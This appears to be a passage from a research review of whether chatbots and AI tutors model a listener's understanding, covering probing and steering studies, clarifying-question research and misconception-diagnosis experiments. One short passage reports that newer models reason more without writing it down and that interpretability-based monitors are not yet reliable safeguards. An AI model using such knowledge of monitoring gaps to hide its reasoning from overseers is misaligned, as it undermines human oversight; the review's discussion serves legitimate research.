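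When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". Neither story gives that answer, but the four steps predict it, because at that stage the activity holds only "drink one", which means tea in the second story and beer in the original. This result would be hard to explain if the model had merely learned which words tend to follow such questions.

The model also has to track who could see what. If Bob can't see what Carla is doing, the correct answer about his belief is "unknown". If the story adds that he can observe her, the answer is "coffee". The researchers copied the model's activity at that sentence from a story where one character could observe the other into a story where he could not, and the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They are less sure how this part works, because stories with only two characters can't show exactly what information the model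 retrieves.

These experiments are strong causal evidence that a model can keep and use a record of who did what and who saw it. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in two other models and a different set of stories. But they tested it only on stories the model already answered questions about correctly, and those stories were about characters, not the model's user. Bob and Carla are each either informed or ignorant, whereas someone learning Quarto might also believe something false.

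### A character who missed the swap

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of false beliefs inside language models. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each version with a statement about the pitcher and trained probes to read both whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

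They placed the probes on attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one word to another. In Mistral-7B, a small model, probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted what Noor believed no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then steered Mistral-7B and another small model, DeepSeek-7B, in the direction representing "the character believes this, but it is false". The table shows the percentage of questions about characters' beliefs that the models answered correctly. The last column counts only stories where the model answered correctly for both versions.

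| Model and steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

For Mistral-7B, this is good evidence that the representation affects the answers. Steering doubled the model's score on false beliefs, and steering in the random direction did not change it. The model also became much better at telling the two versions apart.

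DeepSeek-7B's score on false beliefs also rose by 27 points, but the share of stories where it got both versions right barely changed. Steering seems mostly to have made it more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, whether or not the character was.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that representations of belief become more reliable as models get larger and as developers train them to follow instructions.

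Even when steering works, it can be hard to tell why. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) used steering to raise the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 32.5% to 46.7% on questions about beliefs. Using probes for 45 kinds of mental activity, they found that steering increased activity related to perceiving emotions and reduced activity related to questioning. They concluded that emotional understanding makes models succeed at such tasks. But steering can change many things at once, and any of them might account for the better answers.

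Sahin and colleagues tested whether signals like these are about beliefs. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and it moves after she leaves. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the question is where the photograph shows it. The photograph is out of date, like Alice's belief, but it involves no mind. The researchers also used short computer programs in which a copy of a list keeps its old values after the original changes.

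In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads detected the mismatch in all three cases. The researchers could even steer the model's answers about beliefs with a signal taken from the photograph stories. That signal shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 23.2 points on its internal scale, compared with 20.9 for a signal from the belief stories and 15.6 for one from the programs.

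Sahin and colleagues contrast this with people, who have a brain region that responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. They don't rule out that the model also has parts specific to beliefs. A general signal for "out of date" could still be useful to an explainer, whether or not it counts as a representation of belief. It would help with a listener who had missed a change, but perhaps less with one who had never understood the rule.

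### What this user understands now

It is harder to probe a language model for its estimate of a user's understanding than for a stereotype, because a probe needs examples with known answers. Researchers can create these for a stereotype by telling a language model to play a teenager and labeling the conversation "teenager". To label a learner's understanding, they would need to know what the learner had grasped at each point, which the human tutors were bad at judging.

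*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) comes closer to answering this question than the studies of stereotypes do. The researchers trained probes to tell which of 23 misconceptions lay behind a wrong answer. Even when the model was given only the question and not the wrong answer, the probes identified the right misconception about 40% to 45% of the time. Their F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms, were between 0.31 and 0.35, compared with 0.04 for chance.

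This suggests that models contain information about how people are likely to go wrong, much as an experienced teacher knows which mistake a question about fractions tends to provoke. But in that condition the model had seen nothing from the student, so the probe must have been detecting something about the question. If certain misconceptions go with certain topics, it may partly have been detecting the topic. The study also doesn't test whether the model uses the information when it writes.

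A probe finds only what researchers have trained it to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed at Anthropic that avoids this limit by translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain the information needed to make them. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

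The descriptions sometimes include traits of the user, such as gender or occupation. In one case they helped explain why an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message written in English. The idea that the user's first language was Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions, long before the reply began. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They eventually found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

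The model's output was in effect based on a false picture of its user. But a person's first language is a fixed trait, so this picture is another stereotype.

Researchers can also use the tool to test causation by editing a description and turning the edited text back into activity. When Claude was writing a rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and the model's rhyme changed to match about half the time. In another test, they changed a description to say that the model would be penalized for even numbers instead of rewarded, and the model gave more odd numbers. Neither test involved a user's understanding, but the same method could change "the user thinks each player has separate pieces" to "the user knows the pieces are shared" to see whether the explanation changed.

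The descriptions also contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared them with the text the model had read and found them more reliable about general themes than about details. For instance, a description of a text about Korean history might include a source that isn't in the text. Statements that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

Anthropic has made such tools a priority. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch problems. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

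Wrong details are an especially awkward problem for studying explanations. An explainer needs to know which rule of Quarto has confused a user, and a description may get the rule wrong even when it is right that he is confused about the game.

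## Do chatbots adjust an explanation as the listener's understanding changes?

A chatbot can tailor its first answer using only a stereotype of the listener, for example by choosing simpler words for a child. It can also update the explanation when a reply shows that the listener has understood something or got lost, but a stereotype isn't enough for that. To find out whether updating helps, researchers need real people whose understanding can improve.

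### Telling a chatbot to monitor

In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Leandra Fichtel and colleagues had 277 people spend up to 15 minutes learning about Quarto, black holes or the stages of sleep from Llama 3.1 70B, a model Meta released in 2024. For some participants, the chatbot had a one-sentence prompt to act as an explainer. For the others, it had a longer prompt that defined monitoring and scaffolding and told it to use both.

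| | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in each chatbot reply | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Messages from the participant | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Participants' rating of co-construction (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Statements about the topic judged correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions on using the knowledge answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |

With the longer prompt, the chatbot asked more questions to check what people knew, and people explained more themselves in response. They also rated the chatbot as more co-constructive. But the study didn't show that they understood the topic better, since neither difference in test scores was statistically significant.

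In one conversation, the chatbot asked a question that revealed the participant's mistaken belief, then corrected it in its next reply. It asked what happens to the brain and body during REM sleep, when most dreams occur. The participant answered that the body is asleep but the brain is wide awake. The chatbot replied that the brain is very active but still asleep, and that the body is paralysed so that people don't act out their dreams.

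To find out whether the chatbot did this regularly, Fichtel and colleagues measured how its language changed after people showed that they were confused. They used the Gunning Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and more long words. Of the 14 cases, the index fell by about 10% in the four about sleep and 9% in the eight about black holes, but it more than doubled in the two about Quarto. Including the Quarto cases changes the average from a 9% fall to an 8% rise, so the results are weak evidence of what the chatbot usually does.

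Simpler language is also only one kind of scaffolding. Simpler words would not have helped the man who asked why he should hand over a winning piece in Quarto, because he needed to hear about strategy.

Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt may have helped some people and not others, because more of the people who received it scored very high or very low. The evidence is weak, as the standard deviations were almost the same (16.6 points with the longer prompt and 15.6 without it). People who explained more themselves did slightly better on the test, but this may be because people who understand a topic find it easier to explain.

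The study has two larger limits. It tested knowledge of the topic only after the conversation, so the scores include whatever people already knew, and someone who guessed would judge half the statements correctly. It also used an old model. Newer models do much better on false-belief stories, and they may also be better at acting on a listener's confusion. The study shows that telling a 2024 model to monitor the listener's understanding was not enough to make it explain better, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of current models.

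### Learners at three levels

In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) used newer models. They collected 705 conversations in which people worked with a chatbot on competition maths problems or questions from a professional field. They used a ten-question test to sort the participants into novice, intermediate and advanced learners, and each participant had three conversations.

Some participants compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, which all had the same short instructions. Others used a single model that followed a different strategy in each conversation:

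- Adaptive: reassess the learner's level at every turn, and explain one idea at a time to a novice or up to two to an advanced learner.
- Comprehensive: cover the whole answer and related ideas, in up to ten sentences.
- Socratic: ask one question about the reasoning or give one short hint.

The adaptive strategy is an instruction to update turn by turn, so the obvious question is whether people learned more from it. Lee and colleagues report people's gains by level of knowledge, not by strategy. For the maths problems, they tested people before and after each conversation and calculated how much of the possible improvement they had made:

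Gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

Someone whose score rises from four to seven out of ten has a gain of 0.5. Participants also rated how well the explanations fitted their level, on a scale from one to ten.

| Maths learners | Gain, comparing strategies | Gain, comparing models | Fit, comparing strategies | Fit, comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.12 | 0.02 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
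| Intermediate | 0.10 | 0.17 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Advanced | 0.04 | −0.15 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The gains were small and varied widely between conversations. The negative figure for advanced learners doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots confused them, since they had little room to improve. Someone who drops from nine to eight out of ten has a gain of −1, which lowers the average a lot.

Novices gave the lowest ratings for how well the explanations suited them. The chatbots may not have simplified enough for beginners, or competition maths may just be hard to explain at that level. On questions from professional fields, novices' ratings were about the same as everyone else's.

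The ratings are also a poor guide to learning. Novices who thought the explanations fitted them better tended to learn less (a correlation of −0.32). Across all levels, people who rated the conversation's quality higher also tended to learn less (−0.27). A smooth explanation may feel well pitched because it leaves the learner little to work out. Llama's higher ratings for co-construction are therefore not evidence that it taught better.

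### Scoring the fit of an explanation

Lee and colleagues collected these conversations to check KnowSim, a simulated learner whose knowledge researchers can read at every turn. For each question, a language model builds a graph of the concepts someone needs to understand the answer, with links showing which concepts depend on others. The simulated learner has one of four levels of understanding for each concept: unaware (0), struggling (1), partial understanding (2) or knows it well (3).

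In the simulation, a good explanation raises the learner's understanding of a concept by one level, but their understanding of prerequisite concepts limits how far it can rise. If the learner is still struggling with any prerequisite, their understanding of the new concept can't rise above the "struggling" level. The simulation also limits how much the learner can take in at once. A language model then writes the learner's next message to match these levels.

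Knowledge Gain (KG) adds up the rises over the conversation:

KG = Σ max(0, final level − starting level)

Delivery Calibration (DC) measures whether the chatbot explained the right things at the right time. P is the share of the concepts it explained that the learner absorbed. R is the share of the teachable concepts that the learner absorbed, where a concept is teachable if the learner doesn't yet know it well and is ready for it. The score combines the two:

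DC = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a simulated learner is studying four concepts in Quarto:

| Concept | Depends on | Starting level |
|---|---|---|
| A line needs a shared trait | Nothing | 3 |
| The players share the pieces | Nothing | 1 |
| Your opponent picks your piece | Sharing the pieces | 1 |
| Avoid handing over a winning piece | The shared trait and the opponent's choice | 1 |

In its first reply, the chatbot explains the shared trait, the sharing of pieces and the strategy. Only the sharing of pieces is teachable at this point, because the learner already knows about the trait and isn't ready for the strategy. As a result, only the learner's understanding of the sharing of pieces rises, to 2. The learner is now ready to hear about the opponent's choice, so both that and the sharing of pieces are teachable. In its next reply, the chatbot explains only the opponent's choice, and the learner's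 understanding of it also rises to 2.

Ignoring the limit on how much the learner can take in, KG is 2. The learner absorbed two of the four things the chatbot explained, so P is 0.5, and two of the three that were teachable, so R is 0.67. This gives a DC of 0.57. If the chatbot had explained the sharing of pieces in its first reply, and both the sharing of pieces and the opponent's choice in its second, KG would be 3 and DC would be 1. The opponent's choice is a good topic only in the second reply, so a chatbot needs to track the learner's changing understanding to score well.

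Lee and colleagues ran nine models with simulated learners, with the models' reasoning switched off, and all nine had a DC of about 0.1. Only 11% of the concepts they explained to simulated novices raised the novice's level, and 65% were too advanced or came with too much other material. For advanced learners, 89% of the explanations covered something the learner already knew well. These learners start out knowing 80% of the concepts well, so a chatbot that chose concepts at random would have done this nearly as often.

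This suggests that chatbots hardly adjust what they explain, but real learners may differ from simulated ones. The researchers therefore checked whether the simulated results favoured the same strategy or model as the human results, using pairs with noticeably different effects on people. They did so 73% of the time for maths and 74% for the professional questions, against 50% by chance. Agreement was perfect for maths novices and no better than chance for intermediate maths learners. It was also lowest for the fit of the explanation (67% and 64%), which matters most here.

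### Answering before asking

A chatbot can update its explanation only if it gets evidence of what the listener has understood, and listeners don't always volunteer it. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people and models look for such evidence. The researchers took conversations in which one person taught, supported or persuaded another, and had GPT-3.5 write the first person's next message at each point. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and messages that only acknowledged what the other person had said.

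On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to include an attempt to establish shared understanding, such as a clarifying question. In one English lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" In the teacher's place, GPT-3.5 congratulated her and told her it was a big responsibility.

The gap was narrower in teaching than on average. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did, in about 12% of messages. It rarely asked for clarification (0.6% of messages, compared with 3.8% for the teachers). It also sent fewer bare acknowledgements such as "I see", though this may not matter much, since few people want a chatbot to reply that way.

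Shaikh and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way developers train chatbots. In preference training, a person or another model compares two replies to the same message, and the chatbot becomes more likely to give the preferred kind. The benefit of asking a question usually comes in the next turn, which the comparison leaves out. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who ask how to win at Quarto know the rules and 30 don't. A reply about strategy helps 70 people immediately, while asking whether they know the rules helps nobody until the next reply, when the chatbot could help all 100. A judge who sees only the first reply will probably prefer the one about strategy.

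In UltraFeedback, a collection of such comparisons, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. As Mistral 7B, a small model, was trained on this collection, its choices about when to ask or acknowledge matched people's less and less. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% of its messages, but clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The evidence that preference training makes a model worse at choosing *when* to check is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the model check less.

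Prompting didn't solve this either. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where necessary, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages in the emotional-support conversations, compared with 28% of people's messages. The timing of its questions still matched people's poorly.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined records of people using chatbots. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages and chatbots in 2% of theirs. Chatbots gave users more than they had asked for 45% of the time. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In one set of records, 12% of users' first messages corrected or rephrased something, and after such a message, the user's next message did the same 30% of the time.

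The researchers used these records to test whether models ask clarifying questions when they should. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never asked unnecessary questions, but they asked only about 2% of the time when the test called for one. The test may be too strict, because it counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a message that needs clarifying, and many people who ask that would be happy with a list of causes.

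These models are no longer current. More recently, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reported that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it. This is consistent with theory-of-mind tests, in which a model can identify what a character believes but fail to use that information.

To monitor understanding, a chatbot also has to ask the right kind of question. In Fichtel and colleagues' study, the chatbot often asked whether the person would like to know more about some subtopic. The answer shows what the person wants to hear next, but not what they have understood. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also raises the possibility that people who have answered a chatbot's questions feel understood and so check its answer less carefully, even when it contains mistakes.

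### Asking about expertise first

A chatbot could at least find out how much someone knows before it starts explaining. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, first tested whether a model can tell this from the question alone. They gave GPT-4o exam questions as though a user had asked them. For each question, they had the model rate the user's expertise five times, on a five-level scale from novice to expert or as "unknown". Agreement among the model's answers was 0.41 for one set of questions and 0.31 for the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

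Cao and Huang conclude that models can't reliably judge a person's expertise from a question. But an exam question reveals almost nothing about the person asking it, so "unknown" was often the sensible answer, and GPT-4o gave that answer 83% of the time on one set of questions. People reveal more when they write their own questions. Someone who asks "What's the thing where you divide by *a*?" probably knows less algebra than someone who asks "How do I isolate *x*?"

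A system named PASSING asks the user an average of 1.2 questions before answering. It uses the replies to fill in a form about what the user knows and how they reason, then estimates their level. In tests with people, it identified the right level between 56% and 77% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. A method that relied on earlier conversations was right 16% to 20% of the time, no better than guessing. Participants also found PASSING's answers easier to understand and were more satisfied with them.

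However, the participants were playing roles in which Cao and Huang assigned each a level and a list of concepts that someone at that level would know. Someone pretending not to know a concept can say whether an explanation seems suitable for a beginner, but can't learn the concept from it. PASSING also makes its estimate before it explains anything, so it can tailor the first answer but doesn't check whether that answer worked.

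### Training on hidden states

Kopp and Krämer pointed out that records of conversations leave out the beliefs behind the words, so *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated those beliefs. Its program keeps a record of a simulated user's goals, background, mood and current concerns, and updates it at every turn. One language model uses this record to write the user's messages. Another, called the Oracle, can also see the record and writes the assistant's replies. The researchers then trained small models to produce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone, so the models had to learn to respond as if they had the information the user left unsaid.

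Researchers trained three models, and all three became better at following users' preferences. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, improved from 23.4% to 56.8% on one test. Two of the three also improved at predicting what characters in stories believe and do, but the third, OLMo-3-7B, got worse at predicting both on one set of stories. None of these tests involved explaining something to a person.

A drawback of this method for explaining is that the model learns to mix the replies that suit different users when the conversation doesn't reveal which state the user is in. Suppose 60% of the simulated users who send a certain message about Quarto believe that each player has separate pieces, and 40% know that the players share them. The model will learn to correct the mistake about 60% of the time, whether or not the user has made it. Asking the user would work better, but the Oracle can already see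 what the user believes, so it has little reason to ask. Wang and colleagues leave finding out what real users intend to future work.

Other methods give a model a reason to ask questions. CollabLLM, which Wang and colleagues describe, bases its rewards on several turns of conversation, so a question can be rewarded for leading to a better answer later. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents PUMA, which keeps an explicit estimate of the user's state and revises it after each message, much as SNAPE-PM does. Before replying, PUMA predicts how the user would respond to each possible action. It scores each action by adding how uncertain it would still be about the user to how far the outcome would fall short of its goal, then picks the one with the lowest total. It can therefore choose to ask a question because the answer would reduce its uncertainty. PUMA did better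 than other systems based on language models in tests on counselling conversations, but those tests didn't cover explanations.

### The first answer and the ones after it

Chatbots can tailor a first answer if they have good information about the listener. Steering a model towards expertise changes the reading level of its answers. Participants in Cao and Huang's study preferred answers from a system that had first asked what they knew. Without that information, a chatbot has to infer what the listener knows from the wording of the question, which may reveal a lot or nothing.

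There is less evidence that chatbots adjust an explanation well as the listener's understanding changes. They can do it, as in the exchange about REM sleep, and a prompt can make them check the listener's understanding more often. But the participants in Fichtel and colleagues' study learned no more as a result, and the simulated learners in KnowSim mostly heard things they already knew or weren't ready for. Fichtel and colleagues used an old model and KnowSim used simulated people, so neither result rules out that today's best chatbots do this well with real people.

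Lee and colleagues have released their 705 conversations, including the maths learners' test results, so other researchers could compare how much people learned from the adaptive and comprehensive strategies without recruiting anyone new. They would have to allow for length, because the adaptive chatbot was also told to keep its replies short. A novice might learn more from four sentences than from ten even if the chatbot did not adapt to what the novice understood.

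## Do AI tutors find out what a learner has misunderstood and teach to it?

Tutoring is a strict practical test of whether an AI system fits an explanation to its listener. A misconception is a specific false belief that leads to predictable mistakes, so a tutor's guess about it can be checked, and a new problem can show whether the learner still holds it after the lesson.

### One wrong answer

Suppose a girl works out 182 − 125 and gets 63 instead of 57. She gets this by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so in the units column she does 5 − 2 instead of borrowing a ten. The mistake is an example from *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026), but the lesson that follows is made up.

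The tutor needs only arithmetic to tell that 63 is wrong, but working out how she got it is harder. If she had borrowed a ten and then forgotten to take it off the 8, she would have got 67. An answer of 63 suggests she used the smaller-from-larger rule, though it could also be a careless slip. To check, the tutor can ask how she got it or give her another problem, such as 340 − 128. The right answer is 212, the smaller-from-larger rule gives 228, and forgetting the borrowed ten gives 222.

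Telling her to be more careful would be pointless, because she has applied her rule carefully. A better response is to have her set out 12 − 5 in columns. Her rule gives 13, which is more than she started with, and she probably knows that the answer is 7. The tutor then needs a new problem that involves borrowing, to check whether she has changed her mind. Either method gives the right answer to 268 − 145, but for 253 − 138 her old rule gives 125 and the correct one gives 115.

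*The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes a design for software that works in much this way. An older method such as knowledge tracing first estimates the probability that the student slipped. If a slip is likely, a language model only encourages her to check her work. Otherwise it asks how she got her answer, and her reply helps the system decide whether to give her a hint or send her back to an earlier topic.

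### How often researchers connect the steps

Few studies of AI tutors cover the whole process, from finding out what a learner has misunderstood to teaching to it. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and recorded which parts of the process each one included.

| What the study included | Studies |
|---|---|
| An explicit teaching policy, such as a plan or a limit on how much help to give | 62 |
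| An outcome for the learner or the task | 34 |
| An estimate of the learner's state | 20 |
| An estimate that changed what the tutor did next | 14 |
| All four together | 9 |

More than three-quarters of the 88 studies made no explicit estimate of the learner's state. Most of those that did also used the estimate. The state could be knowledge, goals, mood or a misconception, so the number of studies that modelled misconceptions may be well below 20.

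Many of these studies dealt with only one part of tutoring, such as how to score a tutor's replies, and didn't try to connect the steps. Adak and colleagues also counted a step as absent when its presence was unclear. They warn that including a step doesn't show that it works.

### Noticing a mistake and naming it

Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *MisconceptDialogue*, tested the steps separately before combining them. Their tutors were five small language models that anyone can download. In one test, the models classified students' replies as right or wrong, and three-quarters of the replies were right. Given only the latest reply, the models correctly classified 44% of the right replies and 57% of the wrong ones. Given the whole conversation, they correctly classified 20% of the right replies and 79% of the wrong ones.

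The extra context had mostly made the models more likely to call any reply wrong. This bias looked like an improvement on two other sets of conversations because they contained only mistakes. The novice human tutors erred in the opposite direction. A tutor with the models' bias would keep correcting the girl after she had learned to borrow.

For each of 220 mistakes, the models then had to pick the underlying misconception from a list of 55. With a plain prompt, the best model was right 55% of the time and the worst 8%, compared with about 2% for random guessing. Spotting a mistake and identifying the misconception behind it seem to be different abilities, since the worst model, Mistral-7B, had been the best at telling right replies from wrong ones when it saw only the latest reply.

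Misconceptions are harder to diagnose from real conversations than from a list of mistakes. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used 922 conversations from an online maths platform, in which human tutors had labelled 546 misconceptions. Given the whole list of labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the right one first less often than a keyword-matching program did. The researchers got better results by having one language model write its own guess at the misconception, a search program find the labels closest to that guess, and a language model rank those labels. The best version used a small model that they had trained on labelled conversations.

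Some of the wrong labels were plausible. For example, the system labelled one student as thinking the gradient of a line was the horizontal change, when the student thought it was the point where the line crosses the *y*-axis. Both mistakes are about gradients, but a tutor who acted on that label would correct a belief the student didn't have.

A diagnosis from dialogue also depends on what the tutor asked. In one conversation, a student had chosen 14 as the value of 7². The tutor had him multiply 7 by 7, praised him for getting 49 and said goodbye, without asking how he had got 14. The tutor labelled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the system labelled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both errors give 14. A question about 7³ might have distinguished the two, because multiplying by the exponent gives 21, but the system was reading a finished conversation and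 couldn't ask the student anything.

Mitton and colleagues kept only the cases in which the human tutor thought the misconception at least 75% likely, so the test left out students who had puzzled their tutors. Some of the tutors' labels may also be wrong, in which case a correct diagnosis by the system would be counted as an error.

Other researchers use dialogue to estimate a student's general ability. The system in Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, estimates ability (θ) and the difficulty of the tutor's next question (d), and combines them to predict whether the student will answer correctly:

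Chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − d)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The constant α sets how quickly the chance increases as ability rises above difficulty. If α is 1 and ability is one point higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%.

Huang and colleagues measured how often the system had predicted a higher chance of being correct for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The system scored 65.3% with real students and 76.6% when GPT-3.5 played the student. Such a system might predict that the girl will get 340 − 128 wrong, but not that she will answer 228.

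### Does the tutor use what it knows?

A tutor that uses information about a student should respond differently without it. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested this on 75 moments from sessions where ten children solved equations in an algebra program while a parent helped. Three language models suggested what the parent could say next. The prompts described the child's correct steps, the child's mistakes, the skills involved, the hints already shown and the step the program recommended. The researchers removed one of these at a time and measured how much the meaning of the suggestions changed.

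Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information produced a significant change in suggestions. Llama 3 70B's suggestions changed when the prompt left out the child's mistakes (p = 0.035). GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, showed no significant change whatever the prompt left out.

The test was demanding, though, because it compared the change in a suggestion with the difference between suggestions picked at random from all the scenarios, most of which concerned different moments. A model could adjust its suggestion to a child's mistake and still fail if the new suggestion was closer to the old one than to advice about some other problem. The study is therefore better evidence that the changes were modest than that the models ignored the child. All three models date from 2024.

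Borchers and Shou also had a program rate how well the suggestions followed good tutoring practice. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, did best at responding to mistakes, with 68% of its suggestions there rated as sound, compared with 55% for GPT-4o. When a child was stuck on 4*x* − 2 = 6, Llama suggested asking what the child thought the next step should be, which is a good question but one a tutor could ask any child about any equation.

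An older experiment shows that a tutor can teach well with almost no idea of what the learner has misunderstood. In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) gave people ten minutes to work out what a mystery machine does to numbers. A misleading hint had given each person one of two false beliefs, about which numbers the machine accepts or about what it does with them. The teacher could teach only by choosing which numbers to show.

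One of the teachers was ATOM, a program with an explicit model of the learner. It works out which false belief best explains the learner's answers so far, then picks the example that would do most to convince such a learner of the correct rule. Suppose the machine treats numbers above 2 differently and the learner thinks the cut-off is 4. Among whole numbers, only 3 and 4 can expose the mistake, much as only problems with borrowing can expose the girl's mistake.

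After each minute of teaching, the researchers checked whether the teacher had correctly identified the learner's initial false belief. ATOM was right 71% of the time and GPT-4 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet people learned about equally well from both, and better than from random examples. Ross and Andreas suggest that GPT-4 made up for its poor diagnosis by choosing examples that are easy to learn from, such as small numbers before large ones. Like the human tutors' scripts, this would help most beginners whatever they believed.

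### Giving the tutor a wrong diagnosis

Lee, Woo and colleagues went further than removing information and gave tutors a false diagnosis. They note that doing this to real struggling students would be irresponsible, so they had GPT-5-mini play the student. Its prompt specified which misconception to hold, how much to know and whether to cooperate. After at most five turns of tutoring, it had to solve a new problem that tested the same misconception, and a language model judged whether its answer showed understanding.

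The researchers ran 106 scenarios with each of the five tutors under six conditions, for 3,180 dialogues in all. They then ran another 530 dialogues with the wrong diagnosis.

| What the tutor had to go on | Students judged to have understood |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis and a recommended teaching strategy | 80.6% |
| Correct diagnosis, free choice of strategy | 76.6% |
| Knowledge that there was a mistake, and its own diagnosis | 81.3% |
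| Knowledge that there was a mistake, and no diagnosis | 77.9% |
| Its own detection and its own diagnosis | 79.1% |
| No separate steps, just an instruction to tutor | 78.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 80.8% |

Results did not differ significantly among the six planned conditions. Tutoring with a wrong diagnosis also did not differ significantly from tutoring with a correct one or from plain tutoring. Two judges from other companies scored the wrong diagnosis slightly above the correct one. When the researchers put the diagnosis at the start of the prompt and told the tutor to address it directly, the success rates were 82.1% with a wrong diagnosis and 81.7% with a correct one.

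So the tutors' success did not measurably depend on whether the diagnosis was true. The tutors may not have used the diagnosis. That might have been sensible, since they had the problem and the student's answer, and a diagnosis about fractions plainly doesn't fit a subtraction problem. The simulated student may instead have recovered regardless of what the tutor did, or the judges may have missed real differences in what the student had understood. Lee, Woo and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Their study could also have missed a benefit of about five percentage points, and larger models might make better use of a diagnosis than the five they tested.

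The success rates depend heavily on how the answers are marked. In a separate set of 2,250 dialogues, the judge passed 81.3% of the students' answers to the new problem, while a program that looked for an exact match with the correct answer passed 42.1% of them. The 39.2-point gap was far larger than any difference between tutors or teaching strategies.

Suppose the girl borrows correctly in 253 − 138 but miscounts 13 − 8 as 6 and answers 116. The exact match fails her answer, but the judge can pass it because she has given up her old rule. The judge passed 949 answers that the exact match failed. A more flexible program found the right number in 222 of them, so they had failed the exact match only because of how they were written. In the other 727, the judge had accepted a paraphrase or given credit for the reasoning.

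Three people also marked 100 of the clearer dialogues. By majority vote they passed 88%, close to the judge's 89%, while the exact match passed 52%. The judge therefore seems to measure roughly what people mean by understanding, which is the better measure of whether a misconception has gone. But a school that wants pupils to subtract correctly would care about the exact-match figure too. The type of information the tutor received made little difference under either marking method.

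### Why simulated students are weak evidence

Telling a real student only that 63 is wrong doesn't teach them how to borrow, but a language model playing that student already knows how and may simply solve the problem. In a study by Do, Sonkar and Sachan, seven models each played a student who had given a wrong answer. The feedback either addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception from the same area of maths, or said only that the answer was wrong. The table shows how often three of the models changed to the correct answer on arithmetic problems.

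| Model playing the student | Right misconception | Different misconception | Only told it was wrong | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

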